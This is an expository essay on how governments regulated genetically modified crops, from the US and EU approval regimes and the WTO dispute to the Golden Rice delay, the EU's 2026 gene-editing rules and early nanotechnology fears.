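A genetically modified crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered in a laboratory, usually by adding a gene from another species. They insert the gene into plant cells using a soil bacterium that naturally transfers DNA into plants, or by shooting in tiny metal particles coated with the gene. They then select the cells that took up the gene and grow them into whole plants. Two traits account for nearly all the planted area. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Insect-resistant crops carry a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that lets them make a protein that destroys the gut of certain insects that eat it.

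People objected to these crops for several unrelated reasons. Some feared that a new protein might be toxic or cause allergies. In the mid-1990s the seed company Pioneer added a Brazil-nut protein to soybeans to improve animal feed, found that blood from people with nut allergies reacted to it, and dropped the project. Ecologists worried about gene flow, in which pollen or spilled seed carries the new gene into other fields or wild relatives and nobody can remove it. They also worried that Bt crops would kill harmless insects, and in 1999 entomologists at Cornell University reported that monarch butterfly caterpillars died after eating leaves dusted with Bt maize pollen. Agronomists expected weeds and pests to evolve resistance, as they had with earlier chemicals. Many farmers and campaigners disliked that a few companies owned patents on seed, whether or not the seed was safe to eat.

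Evidence or policies that address one of these fears are of little use for the others. For example, a feeding trial can't show whether a seed company has too much market power, and a fairer patent law would not stop weeds from evolving resistance to herbicides.

### Judging the product or the process

The United States regulates GM crops under the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which the White House's science office issued in June 1986. Officials concluded that existing laws were enough and that agencies should judge a product by its characteristics and intended use, regardless of how it was made. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) would check whether plants might become pests, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would oversee plants that make their own pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would oversee food. In 1992 the FDA decided that most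 GM foods needed no approval before sale, though it encouraged companies to consult it first.

Peel's *GMO Trade Wars* (2005) summarizes the American view as being that GM organisms are "substantially equivalent" to ordinary ones and need no special approval. That is roughly right for food, but a Bt crop also had to satisfy the EPA. For food, a company compares the new plant's nutrients and natural toxins with those of a close conventional relative, and if the differences fall within the range found among ordinary varieties, the FDA treats the two alike.

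European governments decided which organisms to regulate by how they had been modified. Their 1990 directive covered any organism whose genes had been altered in a way that does not occur through mating or natural recombination. Nobody could plant or sell one without official consent, however harmless it looked. The directive that replaced it in 2001 cited the precautionary principle, limited each consent to ten years and required companies to monitor their crops after approval. Both directives exempted older forms of mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds or plant cells to radiation or chemicals and keep any useful mutants, because breeders had done this for decades without evident harm.

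A process-based rule can make sense when a technique is new, because regulators don't yet know which products will be dangerous but can easily find out which ones came from the new technique. But the method may be a poor guide to the danger. Breeders used chemical mutagenesis to make an oilseed rape that tolerates a herbicide, and European farmers could grow it without GM approval, although it encourages resistant weeds just as a GM variety would. A rule triggered by gene splicing would also have missed the Lenape potato, which American breeders produced by ordinary crossing in the 1960s and then had to withdraw because it contained too much of a natural poison.

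The American system was less purely product-based than its reputation suggested. The USDA had authority over plant pests, so in practice it reviewed a GM plant if the developer had used DNA from a pest, such as the soil bacterium used to carry genes into plant cells. In 2011 the company Scotts avoided review of a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass by using genes from other sources and shooting them into the cells. The method of insertion did not affect how easily the grass could spread.

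### One maize, two routes

Pioneer and Dow, another American company, jointly developed a maize called 1507, which makes a Bt protein against the corn borer and tolerates a herbicide. In May 2000 they petitioned the USDA to lift its controls, which had confined the maize to supervised trials. The USDA considered whether the maize could become a weed or harm other plants, took public comments, and agreed in June 2001. The EPA reviewed tests of the protein on mice, bees and other animals, and registered it in spring 2001 on condition that farmers also plant some ordinary maize to slow the evolution of resistant insects. The FDA looked at the companies' data on composition and allergy and had no further questions, and the whole process took little more than a year.

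In 2001 the companies applied through Spain to grow the same maize in Europe. Spanish assessors supported the application, but other governments objected, so it went to the new European Food Safety Authority, which found in January 2005 that the maize was unlikely to cause harm. The Commission then asked for further opinions and put off a decision. Pioneer sued, and in 2013 a European court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. When ministers finally considered the maize in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it, but under the weighted voting rules that was not enough to reject it. The Commission could then have approved the maize but did not. Another vote in 2017 was also inconclusive.

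The European Commission approved imports of 1507 maize for animal feed in 2005, and the scientific assessors had raised no serious objection to planting it. Phillips and Williams note that regulators anywhere have explicitly rejected few if any GM crops on safety grounds. More often, an application stays pending or a company never submits one.

### The moratorium and the WTO case

The 1507 application had arrived during a moratorium on new approvals. In March 1996 the British government admitted that BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably infected people, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. The first shipments of American GM soybeans reached Europe that autumn. In June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. They passed no law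 imposing this moratorium. Approvals resumed in May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of a Bt sweetcorn.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. The European side denied that any moratorium existed. According to the summary in the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006*, a WTO panel found in September 2006 that a moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay. It also found undue delay in the handling of 24 of the 27 products in dispute. The panel faulted bans that national governments had placed on products already approved at the European level, because scientists had enough evidence for a proper risk assessment and the governments had not based their bans on one.

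The panel took a middle position on precaution. According to Oliva and Zarrilli, it allowed regulators the time they reasonably needed to be confident in a decision, and gave more weight to the reason for a delay than to its length. It did not find undue delay for a potato whose application had been pending for more than seven years. But it said that precaution without limits would "swallow the discipline" of the treaty. Officials could decide on an application even when the science was incomplete, and if they wanted labelling, they could have made it a condition of approval.

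The WTO panel "did not examine whether biotech products in general are safe or not", as AFP's *WTO's decision on GM foods in Europe did not cover safety issues* (2006) quotes it, although supporters of GM crops sometimes present the case as a scientific victory. The panel also did not rule on whether GM products are "like" conventional ones, whether Europe may require approval for them, or whether the European approval procedure itself was lawful. According to a trade-press report reposted by the campaign network Our World Is Not for Sale, it also left open the status of the precautionary principle in international law.

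The moratorium is hard to defend as a way of learning about danger. Some caution about the environment was sensible in 1999, when American farmers had grown GM crops on a large scale for only about three seasons. But the five governments would not end their blockade until there were rules on labelling and tracing, a condition that laboratory and field research could not help meet. Labels do give people a choice, which mattered after BSE. That was a reason to pass a labelling law quickly, but a weak reason to leave every application undecided.

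Some of the opposition to GM crops was about what farming should be like, not about safety. In 2015 the EU let governments ban GM cultivation for reasons such as farm policy or land use, and most did so in all or part of their territory. They could then stop presenting these objections as a dispute over toxicology.

### The evidence on eating GM food

The most thorough review is the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). Its 20-member committee heard from 80 speakers, read more than 700 public comments and examined over 900 publications. Most of the evidence was about herbicide tolerance and insect resistance in maize, soybeans and cotton, so the findings may not apply to other traits.

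The committee looked at experiments in which animals, usually rodents, ate GM or non-GM food. Many used too few animals to detect a modest effect reliably. Together, though, the experiments gave sufficient evidence that the GM food had not harmed the animals. Records of livestock health and growth from before and after farmers switched to GM feed also showed no adverse effect. Chemical comparisons found some differences between GM plants and their non-GM relatives, but these were within the normal variation among crops.

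The committee then compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with those in the United Kingdom and western Europe, where they ate much less. Cancer rates in North America did not rise relative to those in Europe, as they should have if GM food caused cancer on a large scale. The committee also found no link with obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, autism or food allergies. Coeliac disease became more common in both the United States and Britain.

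This comparison is crude because North Americans and Europeans differ in diet, medical care and much else, which could hide a small effect. A harm that takes forty years to appear would also not have shown up by 2016. The committee acknowledged the biases in the data and the possibility of subtle effects. But a common or severe illness from the approved crops would have been hard to miss, and the comparison largely resolves the prevention paradox because North Americans, who had less protection, did no worse than Europeans.

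The EU's own research produced similar findings. The European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010) draws on more than 130 projects, which involved more than 500 research groups over 25 years and cost more than €300 million. These totals overstate how much safety testing took place, since some projects aimed to develop biofuels, industrial oils or ways to talk to the public. The report's main conclusion was that GM organisms are "not per se more risky" than products of conventional breeding. The Commission had no obvious reason to play down a danger, since it was funding this research while EU member governments were blocking the crops.

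Later work has not overturned these findings. In 2012 a French team led by Gilles-Éric Séralini reported tumours in rats that ate a herbicide-tolerant maize. The journal retracted the paper the next year because its groups of ten rats of each sex, from a tumour-prone strain, were too small to support a conclusion. An EU-funded team repeated the two-year test with larger groups and in 2019 reported no adverse effects. A 2018 meta-analysis by the Italian agronomist Elisa Pellegrino and colleagues found that GM maize contained about 29 per cent less mould toxin, probably because insects had damaged fewer kernels.

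In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed the herbicide glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, while the European Food Safety Authority judged a cancer risk unlikely. The National Academies did not resolve this disagreement. Even if the cancer agency is right, a rule about gene splicing would be an indirect way to control glyphosate, because farmers also spray it on land without GM crops.

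### Weeds, insects and escaped genes

The agronomists were right that weeds would become resistant to herbicide. Glyphosate-resistant horseweed appeared in Delaware soybean fields in 2000, and the National Academies later found that weeds had become resistant in many places. A farmer who sprays the same chemical every year kills the susceptible plants and leaves the few resistant ones to set seed. Growers of the new crops used less herbicide by weight at first, but the reductions generally did not last.

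Insects evolved resistance more slowly where regulators had planned for it. The EPA required a high dose of Bt protein in the crop and a refuge of non-Bt plants nearby. An insect that survives the Bt crop usually carries two copies of a rare resistance gene. It will probably mate with one of the many susceptible insects from the refuge, and their offspring inherit only one copy, which isn't enough to survive the high dose. Without a refuge, resistant insects mate with each other and the trait spreads.

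The National Academies found that this strategy appeared to work in the United States, but that resistance had emerged on farms with low doses or no refuges. In India the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, is now widely resistant to two Bt proteins. Maize 1507 failed against the fall armyworm in Puerto Rico within a few years of its launch. Farmers lost some yield on part of their land under the refuge rule, which targeted a mechanism that biologists understood. The rule is about the best example in this episode of a precaution that turned out to be justified.

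Harmless insects mostly did better than ecologists had feared. Field studies in 2001 found that few monarch caterpillars are exposed to enough Bt pollen to hurt them. Farms with Bt crops tend to have more kinds of insects than similar farms that spray insecticide. Researchers still disagreed, when the National Academies reported, about whether glyphosate had reduced monarch numbers by killing milkweed, the plant monarch caterpillars eat.

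British researchers found clearer harm to wildlife in trials that ended in 2003. They split around 60 fields per crop in half and planted a herbicide-tolerant GM variety on one side and a conventional variety on the other. The GM halves of beet and spring oilseed rape fields had fewer weeds, fewer weed seeds and fewer of some insects, while the GM halves of maize fields had more. These differences came from how well each herbicide killed weeds, not directly from the added genes.

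Some genes did escape. In 2003, pollen from a trial of herbicide-tolerant golf-course grass in Oregon fertilised other grasses up to 21 kilometres away, and descendants of the trial plants still grow wild there. They are a nuisance for people who manage irrigation ditches, but they have not caused the ecological disaster some opponents predicted.

The benefits were also smaller than promoters had promised. Bt crops reduced losses where pests were severe, and most farmers who adopted GM crops made money from them. But the National Academies found no sign in official data that American yields had begun to rise faster.

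### StarLink and LibertyLink

In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink, a Bt maize from Aventis, only for animal feed and industrial use, because its protein broke down slowly in simulated digestive fluid, as many food allergens do. In September 2000 campaigners announced that a laboratory had found StarLink in taco shells, and manufacturers recalled about 300 products. American grain elevators pour maize from many farms into the same bins, so keeping StarLink out of food had depended on farmers and elevator operators keeping track of a crop that looks like other maize.

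Government scientists tested blood from people who reported allergic reactions and found no antibodies to the protein. The EPA's advisers thought this made an allergy less likely but did not rule it out. Aventis and a seed company later agreed to pay farmers $110 million for lost sales. The EPA stopped approving such crops for feed alone, which was sensible because that rule had failed in practice.

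LibertyLink 601, a herbicide-tolerant rice, had not been approved for sale anywhere when the USDA announced in August 2006 that traces of it had been found in the American long-grain rice supply. Field trials had ended in 2001, and investigators never fully established how the rice got there. The EU demanded tests on shipments, Japan stopped importing American long-grain rice, and prices fell. In 2011 Bayer, which had acquired the rice with Aventis's crop business, agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million.

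Neither episode is known to have made anyone ill. Much of the cost came from the rules, since an unapproved gene can make grain unsaleable even if the gene is harmless. The USDA declared the rice safe three months after announcing the contamination, but that did little to help exporters. Still, containment did fail for crops that companies and regulators had meant to keep out of food. If either plant had carried a gene for a drug or a potent allergen, the same lapse could have injured people before anyone noticed. It was reasonable on this record to approve crops that had passed their safety tests, but not to rely on farms and grain bins to contain the others.

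### What approval cost, and who could pay

Companies treat their approval costs as trade secrets, so the public estimates differ widely. Phillips and Williams found figures from $73,000, for one trait in one market, to $35 million, for permission to grow a major crop in two countries and export it to five more. Estimates for whole projects vary just as much:

| Project | Total cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
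| Major crop trait, industry survey of 2011 | $136 million | 13.1 years |
| Major crop trait, industry survey of 2022 | about $116 million | 16.5 years |
| Disease-resistant potato for one developing country | $1.3–1.5 million | 8–9 years |

The first survey attributed $35.1 million, or 26 per cent of the cost, to regulation, according to Ontario Grain Farmer's *Putting a price on plant biotechnology* (2012). AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022) reports that regulation accounted for 37.6 per cent of the cost and 51.1 per cent of the time in the second survey, or about $44 million and more than eight years. These figures come from large companies with an interest in lighter rules and cover traits sold around the world. The potato estimate, from ISAAA's *Cost of Developing a GM Crop Demystified* (2016), is for a non-profit project with a single market. ISAAA promotes GM crops in developing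 countries, so it also had a reason to make them look affordable.

Even a modest approval cost can keep a GM crop out of a small country. Phillips and Williams report that a first approval in a developing country costs between $500,000 and $5 million and takes two to seven years. A company earning $10 a hectare would have to sell seed for 50,000 hectares to recover the lower amount. They calculate that in at least 40 maize-growing countries it could not recover that amount within ten years of starting the process. Statistics on rejected applications do not include companies that never apply.

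Large companies could spread the cost of approval over tens of millions of hectares of maize, soybeans, cotton and oilseed rape. In 2019 all other GM crops made up less than 2 per cent of the area planted with GM crops. Public researchers produced some useful early varieties, including a virus-resistant papaya that suits small farmers because it needs no extra fertiliser or pesticide. As approval became more expensive, many of these researchers gave up, and those who persisted, such as the developers of the vitamin-enriched Golden Rice, waited many years. In Europe up to a quarter of universities and public institutes had dropped GM projects by 2003, according to *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* in Nature Biotechnology, though they usually blamed lack of funding and doubts about the science.

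The high cost of approval therefore probably increased the corporate control that critics feared. Patents and research costs also favour big companies, and nobody has cleanly separated these causes. But campaigners supported the approval rules partly because they distrusted Monsanto, and Monsanto could afford to comply with them while universities usually could not.

### Europe's new rules for gene-edited plants

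Gene editing exposed the weakness of Europe's process-based law. Tools such as CRISPR, which scientists described in 2012, cut DNA at a chosen place and can change a few chemical letters without leaving behind a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with such new methods fell under the 2001 directive. A breeder who edited one letter therefore needed full GM approval, but still needed none to change thousands at random with radiation. Inspectors could not use a laboratory test to distinguish the two plants if they ended up with the same DNA.

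A Commission study concluded in 2021 that the law was not fit for such plants, and on 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). It creates two categories. Category 1 is for plants that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once officials verify that a plant qualifies, almost all the GM rules stop applying to it. Category 2 plants still need a risk assessment, authorisation and GM labels.

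The boundary depends on the size and number of edits. In a category 1 plant, an edit may replace or insert up to 20 DNA letters, or delete any number. A breeder may make no more than three such edits in any one stretch that codes for a protein, and no more than 20 altogether for each set of chromosomes. Maize, with two sets, can have 40 edits, and bread wheat, with six, can have 120. Longer insertions qualify if they come from plants that breeders could already cross with the crop and don't create a new kind of gene by interrupting an existing one.

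Wheat made resistant to mildew by deleting 30 letters from one of its genes belongs in category 1. Wheat made tolerant to a herbicide by changing a single letter belongs in category 2, because lawmakers excluded herbicide tolerance and the production of known insecticides from category 1, however small the edit. Their reasons were resistant weeds, heavier spraying and harm to pollinators. These are effects of the trait, so for these plants the EU has moved towards judging the product.

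The EU has only partly relaxed its rules. A plant with a gene from an unrelated species must still meet the old GM requirements, and lawmakers saw "no indication" that they needed changing. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's 2010 conclusion that GM organisms are not inherently riskier than conventional ones. The herbicide exclusion is inconsistent too, because it applies to an edited plant but not to one with the same mutation from chemical treatment. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) also criticises the lack of a similar route for farm animals and microorganisms. Lawmakers had a better reason to leave these out, because scientists know less about the risks.

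Opponents object mainly to the loss of choice. In EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), they accuse Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Seed bags must identify category 1 varieties, but food made from them needs no GM label. Governments can ban cultivation only of category 2 plants. Organic farmers may not use either category, so shoppers who want to avoid edited plants will in practice have to buy organic food. The regulation requires the Commission to study whether patents restrict breeders' access to plants, and to propose new laws if they do.

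The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and until then every gene-edited plant remains under the old rules, according to the European Commission. As of December 2026, officials still have to settle what evidence a breeder must submit. The regulation also has a revision clause: between three and seven years after the first decision on a plant, and every five years after that, the Commission must report on how the law is working.

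Using the method of modification to trigger regulation made sense in 1990, when few people had experience of GM plants in the field and nobody could list the dangerous traits in advance. It made less sense each year, as evidence accumulated and new techniques made engineering harder to distinguish from breeding. The NIH revised its laboratory rules about every three months once it had a procedure for doing so. Europe will have put a working alternative in place ten years after the court's ruling and seven years after its own finding that the law was unfit.

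## Golden Rice and the cost of delay

Europe's slow approvals mostly held back crops that would have saved farmers money. Golden Rice is a GM rice meant to prevent blindness and death in poorly fed children, so delaying it could do much more harm. Scientists made a prototype in 1999. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial planting, but a court revoked the permit three years later.

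### Vitamin A and yellow grain

People need vitamin A to see in dim light and to fight infections. They get it directly from eggs, milk and liver, or make it from beta-carotene, the pigment that colours carrots. A child who eats little except white rice may get too little of either. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) cites estimates that more than 125 million children under five are deficient in vitamin A and that 250,000 to 500,000 go blind each year, more than half of whom die within a year.

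Estimates of total deaths vary widely. *An overview of agriculture, nutrition and fortification, supplementation and biofortification* (Dubock, 2017) puts preventable child deaths at about 4,500 a day, or over 1.6 million a year. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 71,600 a year that Wesseler and Zilberman use for India, where they expect the problem to be worst.

Rice plants make beta-carotene in their leaves but not in the starchy part of the grain that people eat. Golden Rice has two added genes that restart the process there. One, from daffodils in the first version and from maize later, joins two small molecules into a colourless precursor. The other, from a bacterium, turns the precursor into a red pigment, which the plant's own enzymes convert to beta-carotene. The early grain contained about 1.6 micrograms per gram, and later lines have up to 35. Breeders wanted a child in a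 rice-eating country to get the recommended amount of vitamin A from a day's rice, roughly 100 to 200 grams.

In 2005 Greenpeace objected that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kilograms of the rice a day to get enough vitamin A. That figure assumed the child got none from other food, and the best later lines contain about twenty times as much beta-carotene as the first ones.

### From the prototype to the court order

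The inventors published their result in 2000, and seeds reached the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines in January 2001. IRRI and the Philippine government's rice institute, PhilRice, spent more than a decade breeding the trait into local varieties. The government issued a permit for commercial planting in July 2021.

In October 2022 Greenpeace and Masipag, a network of farmers, scientists and campaign groups, petitioned the Supreme Court to stop the planting, according to the Inquirer. The court issued a writ of *kalikasan*, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment, and sent the case to the Court of Appeals. On 17 April 2024 that court revoked the permit, ordered PhilRice to stop commercial planting, and halted work on a Bt eggplant.

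Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that the judges cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the environmental effects. The phrase comes from the Rio Declaration, but under its wording uncertainty alone doesn't justify a ban. Stopping a crop until its developers can remove all doubt is closer to the Wingspread version.

PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. In December 2025 the US Department of Agriculture reported that the court was still reviewing the case, the ban remained in force, and government projects to support the rice had also stopped. The court does not appear to have ruled since. In autumn 2025 ISAAA and the industry association CropLife held a workshop on GM crops for members of the judiciary, including representatives of the Supreme Court (ISAAA, *The Future of Food and Law II*, 2026).

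Philippine regulators have meanwhile continued to approve GM crops. In April 2026 they allowed commercial planting of a rice with extra iron and zinc, also from PhilRice and IRRI. Masipag demanded that they suspend the approval, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026). The network argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, and that farmers would replace traditional seed with corporate-owned seed.

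### Counting lost years in India

The agricultural economists Wesseler and Zilberman estimated what India lost by not having Golden Rice between 2002 and 2012. They measured the loss in disability-adjusted life years, which count a year lost to early death as one and a year of illness or disability as a fraction of one. According to an earlier study by Alexander Stein and colleagues, India lost about 2.3 million such years annually to vitamin A deficiency. In that study's pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of them a year, or 9 per cent of the total. Wesseler and Zilberman used this scenario to avoid exaggerating the benefit.

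Ten years at 204,000 a year gives 2.04 million. The published figure is lower because economists usually discount the future, here by 3 per cent a year. Wesseler and Zilberman added up all the benefits from a launch in 2002, with each later year counting for a little less, and got 5.567 million life years. Delaying the launch by ten years means dividing this total by 1.03 ten times over, which leaves 4.142 million. The loss is the difference:

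5.567 million × (1 − 1/1.03¹⁰) = 1.425 million.

About a quarter of this figure represents illnesses that better nutrition can still cure later, so the total is not a count of dead children. Part of it also falls after the decade, because the model assumes that farmers take up new seed gradually, and a programme launched in 2012 would still be catching up years afterwards.

Changing one assumption at a time and repeating the calculation gives very different answers:

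| Assumption | Healthy life years lost |
|---|---|
| Published estimate: pessimistic scenario, ten-year delay | 1.42 million |
| No discounting | 2.04 million |
| Stein's optimistic scenario | about 9.7 million |
| Half as many people eat the rice | 0.71 million |
| Half as many eat it, and it works half as well | 0.36 million |
| Five-year delay | 0.76 million |
| Two-year delay | 0.32 million |
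| No suitable seed before 2012 | 0 |

It is uncertain how well the rice works. In a 2012 trial, Chinese children absorbed its beta-carotene so well that 60 grams of rice would have supplied about 60 per cent of their recommended vitamin A. The journal retracted the paper in 2015 because the researchers had breached ethical procedures. Stone and Glover (2016) object in *Disembedding grain* that these children were well nourished and ate meals with plenty of fat, which the body needs to absorb vitamin A. Deficient children usually eat little fat and often have gut parasites that interfere with absorption. Beta-carotene also breaks down in air, light and heat, and nobody had measured how much survives a month or two in a village store. IRRI acknowledged in 2014 that it did not yet know whether the rice would help deficient people.

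These are good reasons to doubt the optimistic scenario, but they weaken the published estimate less, because it already assumes that the rice would leave 91 per cent of the problem unsolved. The model also holds the amount of deficiency constant, but that can change quickly. In the Philippines the share of children with the deficiency fell from 40.1 per cent in 2003 to 15.2 per cent in 2008, after the government introduced supplements, nutrition education and a law requiring added vitamins in common foods. Wesseler and Zilberman reply to their critics in *Golden Rice* (2016) that they chose India because deficiency has persisted in South Asia despite such programmes.

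The economists valued each life year at $500, a deliberately low figure, which puts the cost of the ten-year delay, the *C* in the break-even test, at about $707 million. If Golden Rice might have done $10 billion of damage, and ten years of waiting was certain to reveal the danger in time, the delay was worth its cost only if the probability of that damage was above 7 per cent. Under the optimistic scenario, the threshold is about 48 per cent. Launching the rice would have cost less than $20 million in publicity and breeding.

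Wesseler and Zilberman then estimated what the Indian government must have believed to delay approval. They assumed that officials expected to wait about ten years to learn whether the fears were justified, and thought the odds were even. Waiting would then make sense only if officials believed that approval carried hidden costs, including political ones, of at least $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year. The economists call this figure an indicator of the opposition's economic power. They inferred these beliefs from the delay itself, so the calculation works only if the government had a usable crop to approve and chose to wait.

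### Whether the seed was ready

The zero at the bottom of the table is close to the critics' position. Glenn Stone, an anthropologist who studied rice farming in the Philippines, and Dominic Glover, a rice researcher, found little evidence that campaigners had held the crop back. The first seeds to reach IRRI were a type that US farmers grow, so breeders had to move the trait into the type that Filipinos plant. More than 14 years later, the best lines still yielded less than the same varieties without the trait. The World Economic Forum's *What's stopping genetically modified golden rice from feeding the world?* (2016) includes Stone's observation that the developers had not even applied for approval.

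To move the trait into a local variety, breeders cross that variety with a golden plant, then repeatedly cross the golden offspring with the local variety. Each cross halves, on average, the share of DNA from the original golden plant, so after six crosses about 1.6 per cent is left. But the new genes stay where they were first inserted. If their position causes a defect, every descendant that inherits them has it too, and more crossing won't remove it. Developers had several versions of Golden Rice, each from a separate insertion, and in one of them the genes were in a stretch of DNA associated with root development.

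Wesseler and Zilberman reply that the approval rules shaped this breeding work. Regulators approve one particular insertion, not the trait in general, and each new insertion needs its own expensive safety file. Without that rule, breeders could have put the genes directly into many local varieties and kept whichever plants grew best. The rule gave them a strong reason to commit to one insertion and spend years crossing it into the other varieties.

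The history partly supports this reply. By 2008 IRRI was testing nine insertions in four varieties, so the rules had not forced it to settle on one at the start. From 2011 it concentrated its trials on a single insertion, GR2R, and the poor yields followed. The developers then turned to another, GR2E. *Development and characterization of GR2E Golden rice introgression lines* reports field tests from 2015 and 2016 that found mostly small differences from the parent varieties, although plot yield still differed in one of them. *Development and Field Evaluation of Near-Isogenic Lines of GR2-EBRRI dhan29 Golden Rice* (Biswas, Swamy and colleagues, 2021) describes breeding the same insertion into a variety that covers about a quarter of Bangladesh's irrigated dry-season rice land. The yield problem thus came largely from the choice of insertion, and cheaper approvals would have made it easier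 to try others sooner.

Even so, 2002 is too early a starting date, although Wesseler and Zilberman defend it as the date experienced breeders and genetic engineers expected at the time. The seeds had reached IRRI only a year earlier, in an unsuitable type of rice with very little beta-carotene, and breeders would have needed several years under any rules. If good seed could have been ready between 2007 and 2010, regulation accounts for two to five of the ten years, and the loss in India falls to between 0.3 and 0.8 million life years. That range still depends on a guess about how fast breeding would have gone, and on Indian farmers and families wanting the rice.

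Courts clearly caused some of the later delay. In December 2015 the Philippine Supreme Court stopped field tests and new approvals of all GM crops, then reversed itself the following year. The 2024 order stopped a crop that had completed breeding and passed its safety review. A 2004 estimate put the benefit of Golden Rice to the Philippines at $16 million to $88 million a year. Reducing this in line with the fall in childhood vitamin A deficiency between 2003 and 2008 gives a loss of roughly $6 million to $33 million for each year the order stands, if the rice eventually reaches the people counted in that estimate.

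Even after approval, Golden Rice might not reach poor children. WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020) reports that Stone and Glover surveyed and interviewed more than 115 Filipino rice farmers and concluded that there was still no clear way to get the rice to those children. Somebody would have to grow the seed in quantity, farmers would have to choose it, and shops in remote districts would have to stock it. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) summarises a later survey of 333 Filipino adults, which found that people were more willing to eat the rice if they had reliable information and expected to find it on sale.

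### Losses that nobody can point to

Some poor people took part in the Philippine case through Masipag, many of whose members are small farmers. Children under five with vitamin A deficiency could not take part, and many of their parents had probably never heard of the condition. A child weakened by the deficiency may die of measles, which will then be recorded as the cause of death. No doctor can identify a particular child who would have lived if the rice had been on sale. By contrast, a farmer whose traditional rice has picked up the new gene can have the plants tested and show a judge the result.

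Regulators therefore hear much more about the harm a new crop might do than about the harm of doing without it. Officials who approve a dangerous crop may lose their jobs, while those who delay a useful one seldom face complaints from the people who needed it. This bias exists even if everyone involved is honest and cares about children's health.

Promoters can also exploit the fact that losses are invisible, much as defenders of a useless precaution can claim that it prevented a disaster. Some accused Greenpeace of mass murder for delaying a crop that breeders had not finished developing. In 2009 the plant biologist Roger Beachy said that Golden Rice had already "helped save many, many lives", although no country had approved it for planting.

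North Americans have eaten GM food for long enough to make it possible to check the fears about its safety. The benefits of Golden Rice cannot be checked in the same way, because no population has yet spent years growing and eating it on a large scale. A supervised release in a few provinces, with blood tests for children there and in similar places without the rice, could supply the evidence. The Philippines cannot easily run such a release while the court's order stands.

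## Nanotechnology and the limits of voluntary reporting

Some of the campaigners who had fought GM crops turned next to nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. The ETC Group, based in Canada, complained in *The Big Down* (2003) that the technology was developing in an "almost-total political and regulatory vacuum". According to Semiconductor Digest (2003), the group wanted a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials and a halt to all research on molecular manufacturing, the building of products atom by atom with tiny machines. Nobody had built such a machine, but shops were already selling sunscreens that contained nanoparticles. The group wanted the moratorium because it feared toxic particles and the halt to research because it feared machines that copy themselves, and evidence about one risk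 was almost useless for judging the other.

### Machines that copy themselves

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described the promise and danger of molecular manufacturing in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. An "assembler" that placed atoms one at a time would take far too long to make anything large, so it would first have to make more assemblers. If every machine copied itself each hour, one machine would become about 17 million in a day. Drexler warned that self-copying artificial bacteria could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario that became known as grey goo.

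Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wide audience in an essay for Wired (2000). He thought scientists would probably learn to build assemblers within 20 years, and that a simple laboratory accident could then destroy all life. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research on self-replicating technologies. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that such technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight were a better response.

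The biologists of 1974 had also worried about something that multiplies, but they could test a real bacterium by feeding it to mice and people. Nobody could experiment on an assembler, so any probability of grey goo was a guess. The break-even test is no help in such a case, because if the possible loss is all life on Earth, even a tiny guessed probability justifies a ban. The same reasoning would justify banning any technology that somebody could imagine causing a similar catastrophe.

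Drexler later withdrew much of the warning, calling the scenario an "obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004). He and a colleague had concluded that desktop factories whose parts could not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody had a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would need. He accepted that such a replicator is physically possible. Because his argument rests on a lack of motive, it is more reassuring about accidents than about deliberate misuse, which he regarded as the chief danger of advanced nanotechnology. Nobody had built an assembler by 2020, when Joy's 20 years ended.

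### Why size matters in the body

The fear about particles had a better scientific basis. Dividing a material into smaller pieces gives it more surface. One titanium dioxide particle a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across has the same mass as 125,000 particles 20 nanometres across, but the small particles have 50 times as much surface in total. Reactions with cells and body fluids happen at the surface, so a material that does little harm when inhaled as a coarse powder may inflame the lungs when the same mass is inhaled as a fine powder.

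Size also affects where inhaled particles go. Mucus in the nose and windpipe traps many of the larger ones. Smaller ones can reach the air sacs deep in the lungs, where immune cells called macrophages engulf and remove them. Some nanoparticles escape the macrophages and enter the lung tissue, and a few may reach the blood. But nanoparticles tend to stick together, so a powder of 20-nanometre particles may enter the lungs as much larger clumps. A toxicologist therefore can't tell how dangerous the powder is from the size of the original particles alone.

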